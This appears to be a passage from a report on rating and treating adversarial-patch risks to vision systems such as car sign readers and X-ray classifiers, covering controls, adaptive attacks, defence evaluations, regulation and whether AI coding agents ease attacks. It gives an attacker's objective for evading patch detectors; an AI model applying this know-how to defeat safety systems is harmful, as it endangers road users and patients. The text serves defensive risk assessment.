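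Pavlitska and colleagues chose to reduce eight of the nine threats they rated for a self-driving car's camera software. They accepted the ninth, a delay in the software's outputs, with monitoring. They propose countering the sticker that hides a vehicle with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Their table has only one risk level for each threat, with no second rating after treatment, so a reader can't tell how much the training would help.

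### What each control changes

| Control | Part of the rating it changes | How it can disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Success rate | The attacker designs a new pattern for the retrained model |
| Second sensor or map check | Path from the error to the harm | The sensor can't read signs, or the map is out of date |
| Physical access control | Feasibility | The attacker finds an easier way in |
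| Human review | Chance of detection | The reviewer gets tired or comes to trust the software |
| Lower operating speed | Impact | Drivers behind don't expect a slow car |

The attack-potential method does not score success rate or detection, so robust training and human review can leave the automotive risk value at 5 even if they stop nine attacks in ten. Their effect appears only in the probability of damage.

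Access control does change the points, but not always enough to lower the risk. Suppose the hospital from the earlier rating restricts who can change stored X-rays, which raises the points for access from 1 to 10. Adding noise to a file then totals 20 points, so its feasibility drops to low and its risk drops from 4 to 2. Adding signs of disease totals 17, which gives a risk of 3. Filing one patient's X-ray under another's name totals 13, which still counts as high feasibility, so its risk stays at 4. The hospital needs a different control for that attack, such as comparing each new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones.

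A modest cut in speed can greatly reduce the impact. In the earlier example, the car that missed a stop sign at 30 mph hit a crossing vehicle at about 17 mph. If it had braked at the same point from 25 mph, it would have hit the vehicle at about 5 mph, and from 20 mph it would have stopped about 3 metres short.

### A stop sign before and after a map check

The copied patch on a stop sign scores 8 points and has a risk of 5 if the attacker needs up to a month to make it. We again assume that each attempt has a 0.10 probability of succeeding undetected.

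The carmaker now adds a map check. If the map shows a stop sign, the car stops whether or not the camera sees one. An attacker who wants a car to run a mapped stop sign has to corrupt the map as well. That might take an expert up to six months and require confidential knowledge and moderate access to the carmaker's systems, which adds up to 17 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 34 points.

| | Before | After, sign on the map | After, sign not on the map |
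|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the easiest attack with a patch | 8 | 34 | 8 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |
| Risk | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of damage from the patch alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability of zero is correct only if the map check never fails, which the carmaker would have to show in tests. If the map contains 95% of stop signs, the probability for a sign picked at random falls from 0.10 to 0.005. But an attacker can choose a sign that isn't on the map, perhaps a temporary one at roadworks, and the probability is then still 0.10.

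If the carmaker treats all stop signs as one threat scenario and uses the highest feasibility rating among them, the map check doesn't change the risk value. Splitting the scenario into mapped and unmapped signs makes more sense. The risk for mapped signs is then 2, and the carmaker can look for another control for unmapped signs, such as slowing to 20 mph near roadworks. If that reduces the impact from severe to moderate, the risk for unmapped signs falls from 5 to 3.

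The map check also introduces a new hazard. If a road crew removes a stop sign and the map still shows it, the car stops for no visible reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. The safety engineers have to assess that failure even if no attacker is involved.

Breier and Hou mention a forthcoming specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which develops the idea of a targeted attack feasibility. This is the rating an attack should have once the controls are in place. A carmaker that set this target before choosing a control would find it harder to claim afterwards that whatever it achieved was enough.

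### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Testing a defence with patches designed before it existed shows only how well it stops those patches. Suppose a carmaker adds software that finds patches and blanks them out. Without the software, an older patch, A, fools the sign reader in 80% of trials. The software catches A 95% of the time, which cuts its success rate to 4%. An attacker who knows about the software might design patch B, which fools the sign reader in only 50% of trials but escapes the software in 80% of those, so it succeeds in 40% of trials overall. If the carmaker tested only patch A, its estimate of the attack success rate would be a tenth of the rate this attacker could achieve.

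This is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind. It needs only a small change to the optimisation described earlier. If p is the model's confidence in the wrong label and q is the defence's confidence that it has found a patch, the attacker looks for the pattern with the highest value of

average over all simulated views of (p − w · q)

where w sets how much weight the attacker gives to escaping the defence.

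Outsiders may not know how a carmaker's defence works, but the rating already accounts for this in the points for knowledge of the product. The carmaker should therefore test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, then add points for how hard that knowledge is to get. If it tests only against uninformed attackers and also adds the points, it counts the defence's secrecy twice.

An attacker may not need a separate pattern for each defence. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world. Keeping the choice of defence secret may therefore protect a product less than the carmaker hopes.

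### How patch defences perform in print

The broadest recent comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which tested defences for software that detects people. The team printed 30 patches and photographed them at three distances, five light levels and angles up to 90 degrees to either side. Defences that did well on image files generally did well against the printed patches too, and they worked better in brighter light.

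The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where detection scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A car's camera views a roadside sign at less than 30 degrees for almost the whole approach. If the result carries over from people to signs, these defences are weakest at the angles that matter most for reading signs. The test used 540 photographs, or 18 per patch, to cover 15 combinations of distance and light as well as different angles. It can therefore compare defences on average but provides little information about any single patch.

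The defence PAD was among the better ones on image files, but several others beat it when the patches were printed and photographed. PAD found and removed the printed patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors. All of the photographs contained patches, so the test doesn't show whether PAD makes this mistake when there is no patch. If it also does this on ordinary streets, it could make a car miss pedestrians even when there is no attacker.

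Even a small loss of normal accuracy can outweigh a large gain under attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose a defence cuts the share of patched signs that a car misses from 60% to 20%, but raises the share of ordinary signs it misses from 0.1% to 0.3%. If one sign in 10,000 has a patch, the car's overall miss rate rises from about 0.11% to 0.30%. The defence reduces total misses only if more than about one sign in 200 has a patch. A carmaker might still want to use it, but only at a few junctions where an attack would be especially dangerous.

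Adversarial training avoids the separate step of searching for patches. *PBCAT* (2025) uses patches to adversarially train object detectors against attacks that someone could carry out physically. The assessor should still test the retrained detector on ordinary images and against new patches, rather than rely on an adjustment taken from published papers, like the one in FRAME.

A defence also has to be fast, because adding 0.3 seconds to each reading makes a car at 30 mph travel 4 metres further before it brakes. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, make explainable decisions and use resources efficiently. Accuracy on normal images isn't one of the four criteria, so a carmaker should check it separately.

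### What the law requires

Most of the rules require manufacturers to deal with the risk of attacks but let them choose how. For cars, the main one is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity in vehicle approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the car security company VicOne.

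According to *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, an approval authority must refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer hasn't assessed the risks exhaustively, including all the threats in the regulation's Annex 5, or hasn't protected the vehicle against the risks it found. The summary adds that tests must concentrate on, but not be limited to, the risks rated high. If a manufacturer rates an adversarial patch as barely feasible, anyone testing the vehicle is therefore less likely to test the patch.

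The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, points out in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, and that they must show how they manage risks from suppliers. A carmaker that buys its sign reader can share the cost of a failure by contract, but it still has to answer to the authority. The contract should at least require the supplier to share test results and to tell the carmaker when the model changes.

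Carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation, but the standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility either, and its three methods are only examples. Two carmakers could follow the standard and rate the risk of the same sticker differently, one at 2 and the other at 5.

The EU AI Act is more explicit about adversarial attacks. *Article 15* (on the European Commission's website) requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't set a test or a maximum success rate for attacks, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

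The article deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar line between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs. A vandal who spray-paints a sign without knowing that cars use software to read it isn't trying to change the software's output, so the paint seems to fall under the rules on faults. A manufacturer that looked only at the paragraph on attacks could overlook such vandalism.

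Article 15 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its duties, largely because the technical standards were late. The regulation also confirms that most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles (*Annex I*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). For cars, the robustness requirement that Pavlitska and colleagues attribute to the Act for autonomous driving will have to come through vehicle law, which the EU intends to amend.

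| System | Main EU rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Road sign reader | UN Regulation No. 155 | Already applies |
| Passport camera | AI Act, if the gate counts as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray classifier | AI Act, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory defect detector | Machinery law, if the detector is a safety component of a machine | New AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

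It is unclear whether the passport camera counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats live face recognition at a border as high-risk if it compares travellers with templates in connected systems, but excludes verifying travel documents. The Commission's *Biometrics* also leaves one-to-one identity checks out of a separate high-risk category, remote identification. A gate that only compares a traveller with the passport photograph falls between these examples. Software that looks for morphed photographs is outside the border-control category when it verifies a passport, but high-risk when it helps an official decide on a visa.

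Under the 2026 regulation, factory software used only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component. This would exclude a detector that checks plastic covers for scratches, but probably not one that checks brake bolts, since a missed crack can endanger people. The brake bolt detector would still have to meet the other conditions to count as a high-risk system.

Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles that ISO (2024) published in December 2024. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the weaknesses of machine learning in cars, and note that it recommends redundancy and robustness testing. It isn't a law, and it may soon change because ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

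In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of an internet-connected medical device to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance lists model evasion among the threats to AI-enabled devices. Here too, the law requires makers to address security, but the guidance on how to do so only makes recommendations.

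### When a rating expires

Five kinds of event should make an assessor reopen a rating, and each affects a different part of it.

- A new model, including a retrained version of the old one, makes different mistakes. The assessor has to repeat the attack tests, but the harm from a missed stop sign is the same as before.
- A new camera, or new settings on the old one, can make a failed attack work or a successful one fail. The physical tests need repeating even if the model hasn't changed.
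- Published attack code can cut the time and skill that an attacker needs, which may raise the feasibility rating.
- An incident gives new evidence about who attacks, how often, and whether anyone notices in time.
- A new use changes the impact. A sign reader that used to show the speed limit on the dashboard becomes more dangerous when an update lets it control the speed.

Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system that was on the market before the AI Act's duties apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. Its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. An X-ray classifier first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 15, while attacks on it get easier. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its maker has until August 2030 to comply. A hospital that buys such a classifier needs to set its own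 date for reviewing the risk rating.

### Whether AI agents make attacks easier

AI coding agents could cut the time and skill an attack takes, as published attack code does. There seems to be no direct evidence of this for physical attacks, because nobody appears to have measured how long people take to reproduce one with and without an agent.

The closest evidence is *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can, on their own, break published defences against altered images. In March 2025 it reported that this was hard for language models but not out of reach, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The task suits an agent because the agent can check its progress by running the altered images through the model and counting the mistakes. It can't test a printed patch on its own, because somebody has to print the patch, put it on a sign and photograph it first.

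Agents probably still save an attacker some work. When Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt a published attack in 2023, they had to fill in missing settings and repair faulty code, which is work that coding agents do well. But their printed patches then failed because of problems that an agent can't easily fix.

An agent's effect on the rating depends on which steps of the attack take the most time. Suppose the copied patch takes eight weeks, which gives it 21 points, low feasibility and a risk of 3. If coding takes six of those weeks and an agent cuts that to one, the attack takes three weeks. The total falls to 8, feasibility becomes high and the risk rises to 5. If coding takes only two weeks and printing and testing take six, cutting the coding to one week still leaves seven weeks, and the points for time don't change. But if the agent also lets a layman do the work of a proficient attacker,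 the total falls to 18 and the risk rises to 4.

A carmaker can measure this on its own product by asking two people with similar skills to reproduce the same published attack, one of them with an agent. It could record how long each spends on code and how long on printing and testing. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but if the one with the agent finishes in under a month, the carmaker should stop giving the attack 17 points for time.
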